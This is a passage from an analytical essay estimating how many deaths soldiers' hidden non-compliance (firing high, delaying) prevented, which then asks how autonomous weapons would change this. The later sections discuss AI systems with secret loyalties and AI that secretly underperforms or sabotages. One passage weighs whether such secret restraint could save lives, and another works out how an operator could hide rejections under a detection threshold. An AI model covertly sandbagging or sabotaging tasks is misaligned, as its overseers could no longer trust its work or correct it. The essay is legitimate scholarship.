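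Easing guilt could still raise compliance indirectly, by making men more willing to join the squad. Orders themselves seem to ease guilt somewhat. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, found that people who gave painful shocks under orders had a weaker sense of causing the result than people who chose freely. They inferred this from how much time people perceived between pressing a button and its effect. But a similar measure gave mostly inconclusive evidence in the later experiment with cadets and civilians, so these findings are weak support for claims about executioners.

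### Drones and cameras

Commanders in Ukraine can now watch an attack live on video from small drones. A battalion could no longer keep a coil of enemy wire as false proof of patrols, because a drone would show whether anyone had left the trench. It has also become harder for soldiers to make excuses for arriving late or to invent obstacles.

Drones are much less useful for checking aim, and from overhead they would have more trouble detecting a soldier who deliberately fires high than one who fires wide. Raising a 90-centimetre rifle by three degrees makes it look only about 1.2 millimetres shorter from directly above. Turning it three degrees to the side moves the muzzle by 4.7 centimetres, which a low-flying drone with a good camera might pick up.

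A camera fixed to the rifle would make it almost impossible to hide a deliberate miss. Tilting the rifle by three degrees spans less than 1.5 pixels in a phone video shot from 50 metres away, but would shift the whole picture by about 80 pixels if the same phone were fixed to the rifle. An officer could review the recording later, so he would not have to be watching the right man at the right moment.

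Commanders may not always want such a recording because, although it would identify the man who fired high, it could also show a court who shot an unarmed person and, if it had sound, who gave the order. A government that expects to stay in power has less to fear from this than one that may soon fall.

Pilots of small attack drones already work under this kind of observation. The drone's camera shows where it is heading until the moment of impact, and a superior can watch the same picture. By 2025 Ukraine was also giving drone units points, which they could exchange for equipment, for strikes they could prove with video. Like the raids of the First World War, this scheme requires proof that is hard to fake, although it rewards success and was not designed to catch merciful pilots. A human pilot still chooses whether to strike, but to spare someone secretly he needs an excuse that fits the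 recording, such as a signal lost to jamming.

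## Estimating how many deaths hidden non-compliance prevented

An estimate of the lives saved by hidden non-compliance has to cover both the fire that reluctant soldiers withheld and the fire that others supplied in its place. The quantity to estimate is the number of people who would have died if everyone had complied, minus the number who actually died:

deaths prevented = *K* × *s* × (1 − *c*).

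*K* is the number of deaths under full compliance, *s* is the share of lethal fire that soldiers secretly withheld or misdirected, and *c* is the share of that shortfall that replacement made up. When a commander deliberately delays carrying out an order, *s* is instead the share of the killing that his superiors could have expected from the troops he held back.

Suppose that full compliance would have killed 50 people and that soldiers sent 30 percent of their fire over the crowd. If nobody makes up for the missed shots, the misses save 50 × 0.3 = 15 people. If others make up for 80 percent of them, the misses save only 3.

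The formula assumes that deaths rise in proportion to the amount of fire, which is reasonable when bullets are few and the crowd is scattered. Under heavy fire in a packed crowd, hidden non-compliance prevents fewer deaths than the formula gives, as in the example of the man facing ten bullets in Beijing.

The formula also works only where soldiers were under an order to shoot. If the paratroopers at Derry had followed their written rules, they would have shot none of the unarmed people they hit. *K* is therefore about zero, and the formula gives no lives saved, however many soldiers aimed high.

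### Working backwards from Znamenskaya Square

Historians usually know roughly how many people died and have to work back to *K*. If *D* is the number of actual deaths, then

*K* = *D* / (1 − *s*(1 − *c*)).

The Petrograd police counted about 40 dead on Znamenskaya Square on 26 February 1917. The table applies the formula to that number, first assuming no replacement and then assuming that 80 percent of the shortfall was made up.

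| Share of fire misdirected (*s*) | Deaths under full compliance, no replacement | Lives saved | Deaths under full compliance, 80 percent made up | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53 | 13 | 42 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 80 | 40 | 44 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 160 | 120 | 47 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 360 | 49 | 9 |

Nobody knows *s* for Znamenskaya Square, so the table shows only how the estimate changes with the assumed value of *s*, not how many deaths were prevented in Petrograd. Without replacement, the estimated number of lives saved rises ever more steeply as *s* approaches 1, so claiming that nearly all the soldiers aimed high implies that hundreds of people would otherwise have died. With heavy replacement, the choice of *s* hardly changes the estimate.

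An ammunition record could rule out the rows with higher values of *K*, but nobody is known to have counted the rounds fired. By the official count, Dyer's troops at Amritsar killed about 23 people per 100 rounds, and the crowd there was trapped. If troops on Znamenskaya Square could not have killed at a higher rate, and a record showed that they had fired 300 rounds, *K* could not exceed 69 and *s* could not exceed 0.42.

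### What makes the shooting stop

Replacement can also come from the same soldiers firing again. Imagine 100 soldiers who fire one round each, where one in five aimed rounds hits someone. If all of them comply, they hit 20 people. If half of them deliberately fire high, they hit 10. If the noise of the first volley makes the crowd run, no one else is hit and *c* is zero. But if the crowd runs only after 20 people have been hit, the officer orders a second volley, which prolongs the shooting and hits 10 more. The total is then the same as under full compliance, and *c* is 1.

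When the order is to kill everyone, *c* will be close to 1 unless a victim escapes. *A Calculus of Complicity* (Beorn 2011) describes a German infantry company that was ordered to kill the entire Jewish population of Krucha, in Belarus, on 10 October 1941. When the first sergeant ordered Private Wilhelm Magel and another soldier, a former divinity student, to fire at four women and an old man, neither aimed at the victims. Because the company still had orders to kill everyone, missing could do little more than delay a victim's death.

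Substitutes can also be worse at the job, which keeps *c* below 1. Nussio and Ugarriza, who study desertion, write that during the Soviet war in Afghanistan, the men who replaced deserters were ill-equipped to fight in the mountains. The Syrian armed forces, by contrast, found suitable replacements for the troops they lost in the civil war. Both examples concern men who left. A commander who does not know that his men are aiming high has no reason to replace them, which is one advantage of secrecy for the people in the crowd.

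### Where the cases fall on the two scales

In the table below, "none" means that the evidence doesn't support any number. The ranges are rough limits based on the evidence for each case, and the true value could lie anywhere within them.

| Case | *s* | *c* | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gettysburg, pretended firing only | 0 to 0.14 | None | At most 14 percent of muskets held several loads, and misfires explain many of those |
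| Western Front truces | None, but high in quiet sectors | Low until raids began | Both sides made their fire harmless, but nobody measured how much |
| Second World War infantry | None | None | Marshall had no data, and most men who did not fire were not disobeying |
| Znamenskaya Square, 1917 | None | None, but above 0 if officers seized rifles | Accounts of high firing come from after the revolution |
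| Amritsar, 1919 | 0 to 0.15 | None, but probably high | Witnesses saw no high firing, and Dyer had ten minutes to correct it |
| Józefów, 1942 | Below 0.2 | About 1 | Browning's 10 to 20 percent includes open requests, and the others finished the killing |
| Sharpeville, 1960 | None | None | Historians dispute both the order and the number of rounds |
| Kent State, 1970 | 0 to 0.8, if the men believed they had an order | About 0 | At least 48 of 61 bullets hit nobody, and 13 seconds left no time for replacement |
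| Derry, 1972 | Does not apply | Does not apply | *K* is about zero |
| East German border | None | 0 or 1 in each escape | Trials mostly leave out escapes in which every guard shot wide |
| Beijing soldiers, 1989 | None | None, but probably high | A handful of accounts from 200,000 men |
| Beijing, 28th Group Army | About 0.07 of the force | About 1 for the square, low at Muxidi | One of 14 group armies, if all were the same size |
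| Syria, the line "Jamal" described | 0 to 0.4 | None, but probably high | 35 of the 85 men were soldiers, and intelligence agents fired beside them |
| Lagos, 2020 | None | None | The soldiers' orders are unknown |
| Myanmar, police in two regions | Near 1, by their own account | Low while the army stayed away | They agreed with protesters to avoid each other |
| Bangladesh, 5 August 2024 | None | None, but above 0 | Most soldiers stood by, but the police kept shooting |

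At Józefów the formula gives an answer close to zero, because it multiplies whatever the evaders withheld by 1 − *c*. For Amritsar it gives an upper limit of 67 deaths prevented. This assumes that every soldier fired his first five rounds over the wall and nobody made up for it, in which case full compliance would have killed 379 / 0.85 = 446 people. Given what the witnesses said, the most likely number prevented is zero.

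The number of people the Syrian soldiers spared also has an upper limit. Jamal said that five people were hit. Suppose all 35 soldiers aimed high, all 50 agents aimed to hit, and every man fired the same amount. Together they would have hit 8 or 9 people if the soldiers had complied, so the soldiers spared three or four from injury or death. The true figure is smaller if an agent was firing the jeep's machine gun.

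For a lone fugitive on the East German border, *K* is a probability. At the hit rate of the 1984 shooting, Andreas K.'s 12 shots would have had a 39 percent chance of hitting someone. If he fired wide on purpose, he removed that risk, but *c* turned out to be 1 for Gueffroy.

The 28th Group Army is the case most likely to have prevented many deaths, because no other unit is known to have fired in its place on the crowd around it. But its figure of 0.07 is a share of the troops in Beijing, most of the killing happened along a few routes, and *K* at Muxidi is unknown. With so many unknowns, a total across the cases would be meaningless.

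### Deaths on other days and in other places

The formula covers one shooting, but weak fire can lead to another by convincing a crowd that it is safe to stay, as it seems to have done in Petrograd. In the first example above, 35 people die when soldiers misdirect 30 percent of their fire, compared with 50 under full compliance. Suppose the crowd would flee after the deadlier volley, but after the weaker one there is a chance *q* that it stays and faces a second volley like the first. Expected deaths are then 35 + 35*q*, which is more than 50 once *q* passes about 43 percent.

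Shots that spare the people in front can also lead to deaths elsewhere, as Lieutenant N's may have done at Derry. A commander who thinks his men are too gentle may replace them with a harsher unit or a machine-gun crew. The replacements may kill people days later in another street, and nobody would connect those deaths with the soldiers who fired high.

The formula also leaves out the largest possible benefit, which is that hidden non-compliance might help to bring down a regime that is killing people every day. The UN's figures for the Syrian crackdown in 2011 come to about 15 deaths a day, so ending it one day sooner would have saved as many people as the soldiers in the first example did. Helping to bring down such a regime could easily save more lives than soldiers save directly by missing, holding fire or delaying.

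A regime's fall can also lead to deaths. Ashley analysed nonviolent revolutions from 1945 to 2013 and found that defection by security forces significantly increased the likelihood of later coups and civil wars. Defectors endanger the new government because they have weapons and their own political aims. This finding may not apply to soldiers who fired high but stayed in the ranks, because they had no separate armed faction behind them.

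### Research on defection and the fate of uprisings

Political scientists have studied whether disloyal soldiers help uprisings succeed, but they have mostly studied open disloyalty. Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and reported that defections by security forces made nonviolent campaigns 46 times more likely to succeed.

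That number is a relative risk ratio, so it multiplies the odds of success, not the probability. For example, if a campaign without defections has a 25 percent chance of success, its odds are 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 46 gives about 15 to 1, or a 94 percent chance. The effect is still very large, but the estimate comes from only 94 nonviolent campaigns.

It is uncertain whether defections helped campaigns succeed or resulted from their success. Stephan and Chenoweth counted defections up to the end of each campaign, so some soldiers may have changed sides because the campaign was already winning. Both researchers acknowledge that their design cannot establish causality. Defections occurred in only 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns, and Nennstiel points out that the record does not support scholars who call defection necessary for success.

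*Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) found a smaller difference. It identified 40 mostly peaceful uprisings between 1946 and 2014 in which the police had failed and the ruler needed the army.

| What the army did | Uprisings | Ruler gone within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Used large-scale violence against protesters | 19 | 12 (63 percent) |
| Shifted its loyalty without a coup | 15 | 13 (87 percent) |
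| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 (100 percent) |

A coup removes the ruler almost by definition, so the useful comparison is between the first two rows. The ratio of rulers who fell to rulers who survived was about four times as high when the army shifted its loyalty as when it obeyed. This difference is not directly comparable with the figure of 46, because Croissant and colleagues used different cases and counted a ruler's exit rather than a campaign's success. But their data do show how often rulers fell even when the army obeyed.

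Critics have since challenged the wider claims of this research. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, re-examined Chenoweth and Stephan (2011), *Why Civil Resistance Works*, the book that grew out of the article. He found that adding just one failed nonviolent campaign to the data could, on average, overturn the book's main finding that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. Failed nonviolent campaigns are also the most likely to be missing from the data, because peaceful movements that governments crush early get little attention.

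Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reported that the book had misstated some results and that others changed under reasonable alternative models. Chenoweth and Stephan published an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. In August they defended the evidence in a new working paper, listed in Chenoweth's *Data Projects*.

This dispute is about nonviolence and violence, and mostly doesn't address the effect of defection. But the campaigns missing from the data matter for both questions. The data understate how much defection helps if those campaigns failed while the army stayed loyal, and overstate it if they failed even though some troops defected.

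None of this measures hidden non-compliance well, because of how researchers define defection. Stephan and Chenoweth counted only "large-scale, systematic breakdowns" in carrying out orders and left out routine individual defections. Croissant and colleagues defined defection as a decision by the military as an institution. They classed China in 1989 and Syria in 2011 as repression, so Xu Feng's radio silence and the Syrian conscripts' firing in the air both count as obedience. Dworschak's 2020 study, summarised in Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?*, defined defection as switching sides and openly supporting the opposition.

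*Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016) came closer by including shirking, which it describes as standing idly by and not following orders to repress. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a new dataset. But any dataset of past campaigns can include only the disobedience that somebody noticed and wrote down, so it will miss the best-hidden cases.

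Many unwilling people may never defect. *Police officers who oppose the Myanmar military coup* describes officers who stayed in the force because they feared prosecution, torture and loss of livelihood for themselves and their families. If such people quietly weaken a crackdown and the regime falls, the data will show a regime that fell although its forces obeyed. This would make open defection look less important by comparison. Croissant and colleagues attribute most of the 12 falls after repression to pressure from inside the regime, but their data could not show whether soldiers who aimed high contributed.

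These studies also measure whether a ruler fell or a campaign succeeded, not how many people died. An uprising can succeed after a massacre or fail without one, so even a perfect estimate of how much defection helps uprisings succeed would not give *s*, *c* or *K*.

### Studies that could narrow the range

One useful approach is to compare units that received the same order in the same place. The battalion of the soldiers at Krucha allows such a comparison. *Ordinary Soldiers*, a US Holocaust Memorial Museum teaching case study by Beorn, Frey and colleagues, reports that the battalion commander told his three company commanders in early October 1941 to kill all the Jews in their areas. One complied at once, another reportedly refused, and the third tried to ignore the order until it came in writing. The case study notes that it is hard to find officers who responded so differently to one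 illegal order in the same situation.

A historian could count the Jews killed in each company's area after a week and again after a year. The difference between areas after a week would reflect the commanders' choices, and any difference left after a year would be the part that killings by replacements had not made up. Three companies are too few for a reliable estimate, and the commander who refused did so openly, but the method would work just as well for one who only pretended to be late.

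The same comparison is harder with soldiers who fire high, because chance affects the number of deaths. Suppose that, facing similar crowds, a unit that complies fully would be expected to kill 50 people, and a unit that misdirects 30 percent of its fire would be expected to kill 35. If each death were an independent random event, two equally willing units would still differ by 15 or more about one time in ten. Chance differences that large would be more common in practice because deaths cluster: one bullet can hit two people, and one street can be more crowded than the next. Researchers would need several such pairs, with similar distances and crowds, before they could attribute the gap to the soldiers' aim.

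Ballistic records could give much better evidence about individuals. A rifle barrel leaves marks on each bullet, so investigators can fire test rounds from every soldier's rifle and compare them with the bullets they recover. Together with a count of the ammunition each man used, this could show, for example, that one soldier fired ten rounds and eight of them hit a wall five metres up. Investigators would also need to check the soldier's orders, to rule out that he was told to fire warning shots.

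Bullets are hard to trace to the soldiers who fired them because they break up or fly over the rooftops. Soldiers who missed would be the hardest to identify, since surgeons and pathologists look for the bullets that hit people, but few investigators search the upper floors for the others. Even in the Gueffroy case, where only three guards had fired, the court could not establish whose bullet had gone through Christian G.'s foot.

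Personnel files that become available after a regime falls could correct the bias in trials. The East German border troops reported every attempted escape, including those in which nobody was hurt. Where the reports survive, a researcher could match each guard's shots with his marksmanship scores and with what he told superiors who asked whether he would shoot. A guard whose shots spread half as widely should hit a small target about four times as often, so the best marksmen should have hit far more fugitives than the worst at the same distance. If they did not, poor aim would be unlikely to explain the misses.

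The answers about willingness to shoot would be less useful than the scores, because a guard who had learned to say yes would appear in the files as willing even if he was not.

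## What changes when machines do the shooting

A soldier who does the shooting can deliberately aim high. Machine enforcers, such as the SM-70, remove that option because they fire without him. The argument that they would make repression deadlier has four steps.

1. Rulers have needed many people to carry out a violent crackdown.
2. Some of those people secretly did less than their orders demanded.
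3. Machine enforcers would not hold back in this way.
4. They would therefore carry out more of a ruler's orders in full.

History supports the first step well. Even Dyer needed 50 riflemen, and the Chinese leadership sent about 200,000 troops to Beijing. The second step is true of some soldiers, though in most cases nobody knows how many. The best-known published versions of the argument rely mainly on open refusal, which is easier to document.

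### Open refusal in the published arguments

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic made an early version of the argument in *Losing Humanity* (2012). They wrote that compassion restrains human soldiers, and that a dictator with emotionless robots could attack his own people without fearing that his troops would turn on him. Troops who turn on their ruler disobey openly, but compassion could also lead a soldier to pretend to obey and secretly fire high.

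The two groups also argued in Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell peaceful protesters from violent ones, and could not calm someone down by talking. Mistakes about who is violent would kill people even if nobody had ordered it. The inability to talk has more to do with obedience, because protesters can also try to persuade soldiers. At Muxidi, people showed soldiers bloodstained clothes to convince them that the army had been killing civilians, but a crowd could not win over a machine this way.

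Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extended the argument beyond soldiers in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and AI could replace many of them with systems loyal to one person. The researchers also worried about AI systems with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve their official owner but serve the person who built them. Like a soldier who misses on purpose, such a system would disobey in secret, but its disobedience would help someone seize power.

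The AI company Anthropic publishes a document, *Claude's Constitution*, on how it wants its Claude models to behave. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that people seizing power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check. They want Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse to help, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic.

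But the same document rules out hidden avoidance. The model may decline a task without giving its reasons, but it should make clear that it is not helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector". It should not do worse work while implying it is doing its best, or sabotage tasks that its legitimate overseers assign. Such open refusal resembles the conduct of the Beijing commander Xu Qinxian, who told his superiors no, rather than that of Xu Feng, who said he could not receive orders.

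Askell and colleagues reason that people cannot yet verify whether an AI system has good values. If a model secretly underperformed whenever it judged an order to be wrong, its overseers could not tell good judgement from a dangerous fault. However, the ban on secret underperformance also forbids secret restraint that would have saved lives. A stolen model does not owe the thief the support it owes its overseers, but the strong rule against deceiving people has no similar exception.

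### Weapons that already fire without a person choosing each target

In 2024 a swarm of ten autonomous drones struck a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two soldiers, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks it was probably the first time autonomous drones had killed people. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets within an area people had selected. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", he said, though he has a commercial reason to make his drones sound that reliable. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that weapons of this kind killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

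His account conflicts with Human Rights Watch's *Sweden Should Oppose Killer Robots* (2025), which stated in April 2025 that humans still made the final decision on specific attacks. If the Bakhmut attack is dated correctly, that statement was already out of date. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, so it is more useful here to ask where a person could still secretly hold back.

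| Weapon | Who or what selects the target | Where someone could secretly hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Piloted attack drone | The pilot | At each strike, with an excuse that fits the video |
| Israel's Gospel and Lavender software, used in Gaza | People, with information from the software | At each decision |
| Loitering munition that searches for its own target | The weapon, after someone launches it | Before launch |
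| The swarm near Bakhmut | AI, within an area people selected | Before launch, for example by selecting an empty area |
| SM-70 | Nobody, since it fired when anyone touched the wire | During installation or maintenance |

Armies also use unmanned systems for work that doesn't involve shooting at people. Oliverio (2026) reports in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* that American soldiers at Fort Bragg tested obstacle-breaching machines in August to reduce their own exposure to danger. As with the SM-70, an army's interest in such machines does not show that it distrusts its soldiers.

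Police robots that kill have been much rarer. In July 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman by using a robot to place an explosive charge near him. Officers controlled the robot remotely and decided to detonate the charge, so the robot did not act autonomously. Human Rights Watch expects police forces to use autonomous weapons too. At least 129 countries support negotiating a treaty on such weapons, and Human Rights Watch wants the treaty to cover policing as well as war.

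The autonomous attacks in Ukraine are poor evidence about how machines would handle a protest. A weapon that kills everyone in a field would be poorly suited to dispersing a crowd, because a ruler usually wants most of the protesters to go home.

### The people who remain

Machines still need people to program, arm, repair and launch them, and those people can secretly disobey. A technician can report a fault that does not exist, an operator can mark the wrong street on a map, and a commander can keep the machines in their depot while he asks for clearer orders. Most of these are forms of delay, and one person could use them to withhold far more firepower than a rifleman does by missing.

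Suppose five technicians maintain the software for 100 armed robots facing a crowd. Each technician has a 10 percent chance of secretly sabotaging it, and one act of sabotage stops every robot. The chance that the robots fail is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. If instead 100 soldiers each had a 10 percent chance of firing high, about ten would do so and the other 90 would shoot at the crowd. On these invented numbers, the crowd is safer on average with the robots, but its safety depends on a few technicians, whom the government can vet much more easily than thousands of conscripts.

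The technicians would probably also be less reluctant than soldiers. They would work far from the crowd and never pull a trigger, much like Milgram's subjects when someone else gave the shocks. Some might not know what the machines were going to do that day.

An operator who has to approve each target is closer to the killing, but he may have little time to think. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics raised this problem at a hearing in Washington in September. If software proposes a target every 20 seconds and a proper check takes two minutes, one operator can check only one target in six, and any others he approves go through without a proper check.

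An operator who wanted to avoid killing could still reject some targets by claiming to doubt the identification, but the system would record how often he did so. Suppose operators normally reject 5 percent of proposals, or about 10 in 200. Someone who rejected 15 would not stand out, because about 8 percent of ordinary operators would reject at least that many by chance. Rejecting 60 would be hard to explain. He could therefore spare perhaps five people in 200 before his rejection rate began to look suspicious.

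### What the logs would show

Software that aims a gun has to calculate where to point it, so its designers can easily make it record the direction and time of every shot. With such a log, a reluctant soldier could not hide behind poor aim or a confused volley. Investigators could also use it to answer some questions they could not answer about human shooters, such as who fired the bullet that went through Christian G.'s foot.

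But the state would usually hold the log. After the Sharpeville shooting, the police "misplaced" their ammunition records, and the Stasi had the border regiment's written records of Gueffroy's death destroyed. Deleting a computer file is easier, unless copies exist outside the government's control. A commander who expects a trial might switch off the logging in advance, which would also make it somewhat easier again for his operators to avoid killing without being caught.

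Even with a complete log, it may be unclear who is to blame. Human Rights Watch warns of an accountability gap, because a court may struggle to convict an operator for the unpredictable actions of a machine he could not understand. In the SM-70 trials, the courts convicted people higher up the chain of command, which suggests that someone can still be held responsible in some cases. But the SM-70 was simple, and nobody could plausibly claim to have been surprised by its behaviour.

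### Arkin's case for machines without fear

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that armed robots could kill fewer people than soldiers do. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he points out that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the threat is certain. It also would not shoot out of fear, anger or revenge.

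Several of the shootings in which investigators counted the rounds support him. At Kent State, guardsmen killed four students, probably without an order to fire. In Derry, a machine that fired only within the soldiers' written rules could have saved 13 lives. That is more than anyone can confidently credit to deliberate missing in most of the cases. Machines that shared data about their own fire might also avoid confusion like that caused by Lieutenant N's shots.

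Arkin's point about fear helps much less when the order itself is to kill. Dyer wanted his men to shoot into the densest parts of the crowd, and a machine unaffected by fear would have done so more accurately. At Józefów, machines would have carried on without the distress the policemen felt, which was a problem for their superiors and seems to have led them to change the battalion's work.

Beijing is an intermediate case. The troops had orders to reach the square no matter what, but some of the soldiers in Wang Yongli's column seem to have fired into the crowd out of fear and rage. Machines without fear or rage might have killed fewer or more people along the avenue than those soldiers did, depending on how commanders had instructed them to treat people in the way.

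Besides the absence of fear, Arkin's proposal relies on an "ethical governor", software he designed to check each proposed use of force against the laws of war and block any that would break them. A working governor could stop a machine from carrying out an order to massacre civilians. But the design also allowed a human operator to override the block, so the protection would depend partly on who had that power.

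### Refusals that someone can switch off

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter argue that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when their users order them to break it. Otherwise, a government could acquire what they call "AI henchmen", which carry out illegal orders that some human officials would refuse.

A machine that follows the law can still do wrong if its designers give it a bad law. The European Court of Human Rights rejected an East German guard's argument that his shooting had been legal at the time. A machine in his place would have fired if it followed the border regime's reading of the law rather than the court's. Askell and colleagues recognise that laws can change in ways that help someone concentrate power, and say that Claude's support for checks on power need not depend on what the law requires.

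Governments and companies are already arguing over who sets the limits on autonomous weapons. *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo in January apparently dropped a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anthropic said it had drawn a red line at fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the company be labelled a "supply chain risk", and soon signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use" of its products.

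This resembles replacing a supplier that objects with another. It does not show that OpenAI's models have fired any weapon. But a contract that permits any lawful use leaves open who decides what is lawful, and it does not by itself prevent a weapon from carrying out an unlawful order. A model inside a weapon also might not follow Anthropic's published rules, which cover the company's general-access models and do not fully fit some of its specialised ones.

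*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a commentary on the California Law Review's website, finds the constitution's treatment of conscientious objection its most striking feature. It notes that we normally reserve this idea for people whose conscience we think deserves respect, such as soldiers and doctors. The comparison is weaker in practice than it sounds, because whoever controls a model can retrain it to change what it refuses, while an army cannot change a soldier's conscience overnight.

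A commander can also test a machine in advance by running a thousand simulated orders, and alter or replace it if it refuses to fire on crowds. East German commanders could only ask each guard whether he would shoot, and some guards may have learned to say yes. A soldier who plans to aim high can hide his intention until he faces the crowd.

A built-in refusal can stop every machine at once. If each of 100 soldiers has a 30 percent chance of holding back, about 30 will hold back and about 70 will shoot. If 100 robots run the same software, and it has a 30 percent chance of blocking the order, there is a 70 percent chance that all 100 shoot and a 30 percent chance that none do. The average number of refusals is the same, but a refusal by all 100 would be much harder to work around quickly. A built-in refusal could also deter a ruler from giving the order, if he knows about it and cannot remove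 it.

### Fewer secret misses and faster replacement

In the formula for deaths prevented, *s* is the share of fire that soldiers secretly withhold. Replacing the soldiers with machines could push *s* towards zero. AI systems can also underperform on purpose, but this isn't a reliable protection for a crowd, because the same hidden failure could just as easily get people killed.

Machines held in reserve could raise *c* towards one even if soldiers still do most of the shooting. In a hypothetical crowd, full compliance would kill 80 people, *s* is 0.25 and *c* is 0.4.

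| Force | *s* | *c* | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers only | 0.25 | 0.4 | 12 |
| Machines replace half of the soldiers | 0.125 | 0.4 | 6 |
| All the soldiers stay, with machines in reserve | 0.25 | 0.9 | 2 |

In this example, the reserve does more harm than replacing half of the soldiers. But the commander has to notice the shortfall before he can use the reserve. If the soldiers' high shots frighten the crowd away, he has no reason to send in the machines, and *c* stays low. The reserve might also discourage soldiers from missing, since a man who expects a robot to kill the people he spares may conclude, like the policeman at Józefów, that he cannot save anyone.

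How much machines would change depends on the value of *c* before they arrived. At Józefów, *c* was already about 1, so machines could hardly have raised the number of deaths. They would matter more where no willing shooter was available, as in the towns in Myanmar where local police secretly agreed with protesters to avoid each other.

Machines could also change how often rulers give the order to shoot, which the formula leaves out. Bangladesh's junior officers told their army chief that they did not want to shoot, and two days later the army mostly stood by as the crowds marched. A ruler with enough machines would have less reason to worry about what his officers thought. He could order shootings that he would not have risked with human troops, and these might well kill more people than secret misses used to save.

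Human Rights Watch warns that fear of autonomous weapons could keep people from protesting. In Petrograd, people kept returning to the streets partly because lenient troops had made them seem safe. If people believed that machines would always carry out an order to fire, many would stay at home. Fewer people might then be shot, but the ruler would be harder to remove.
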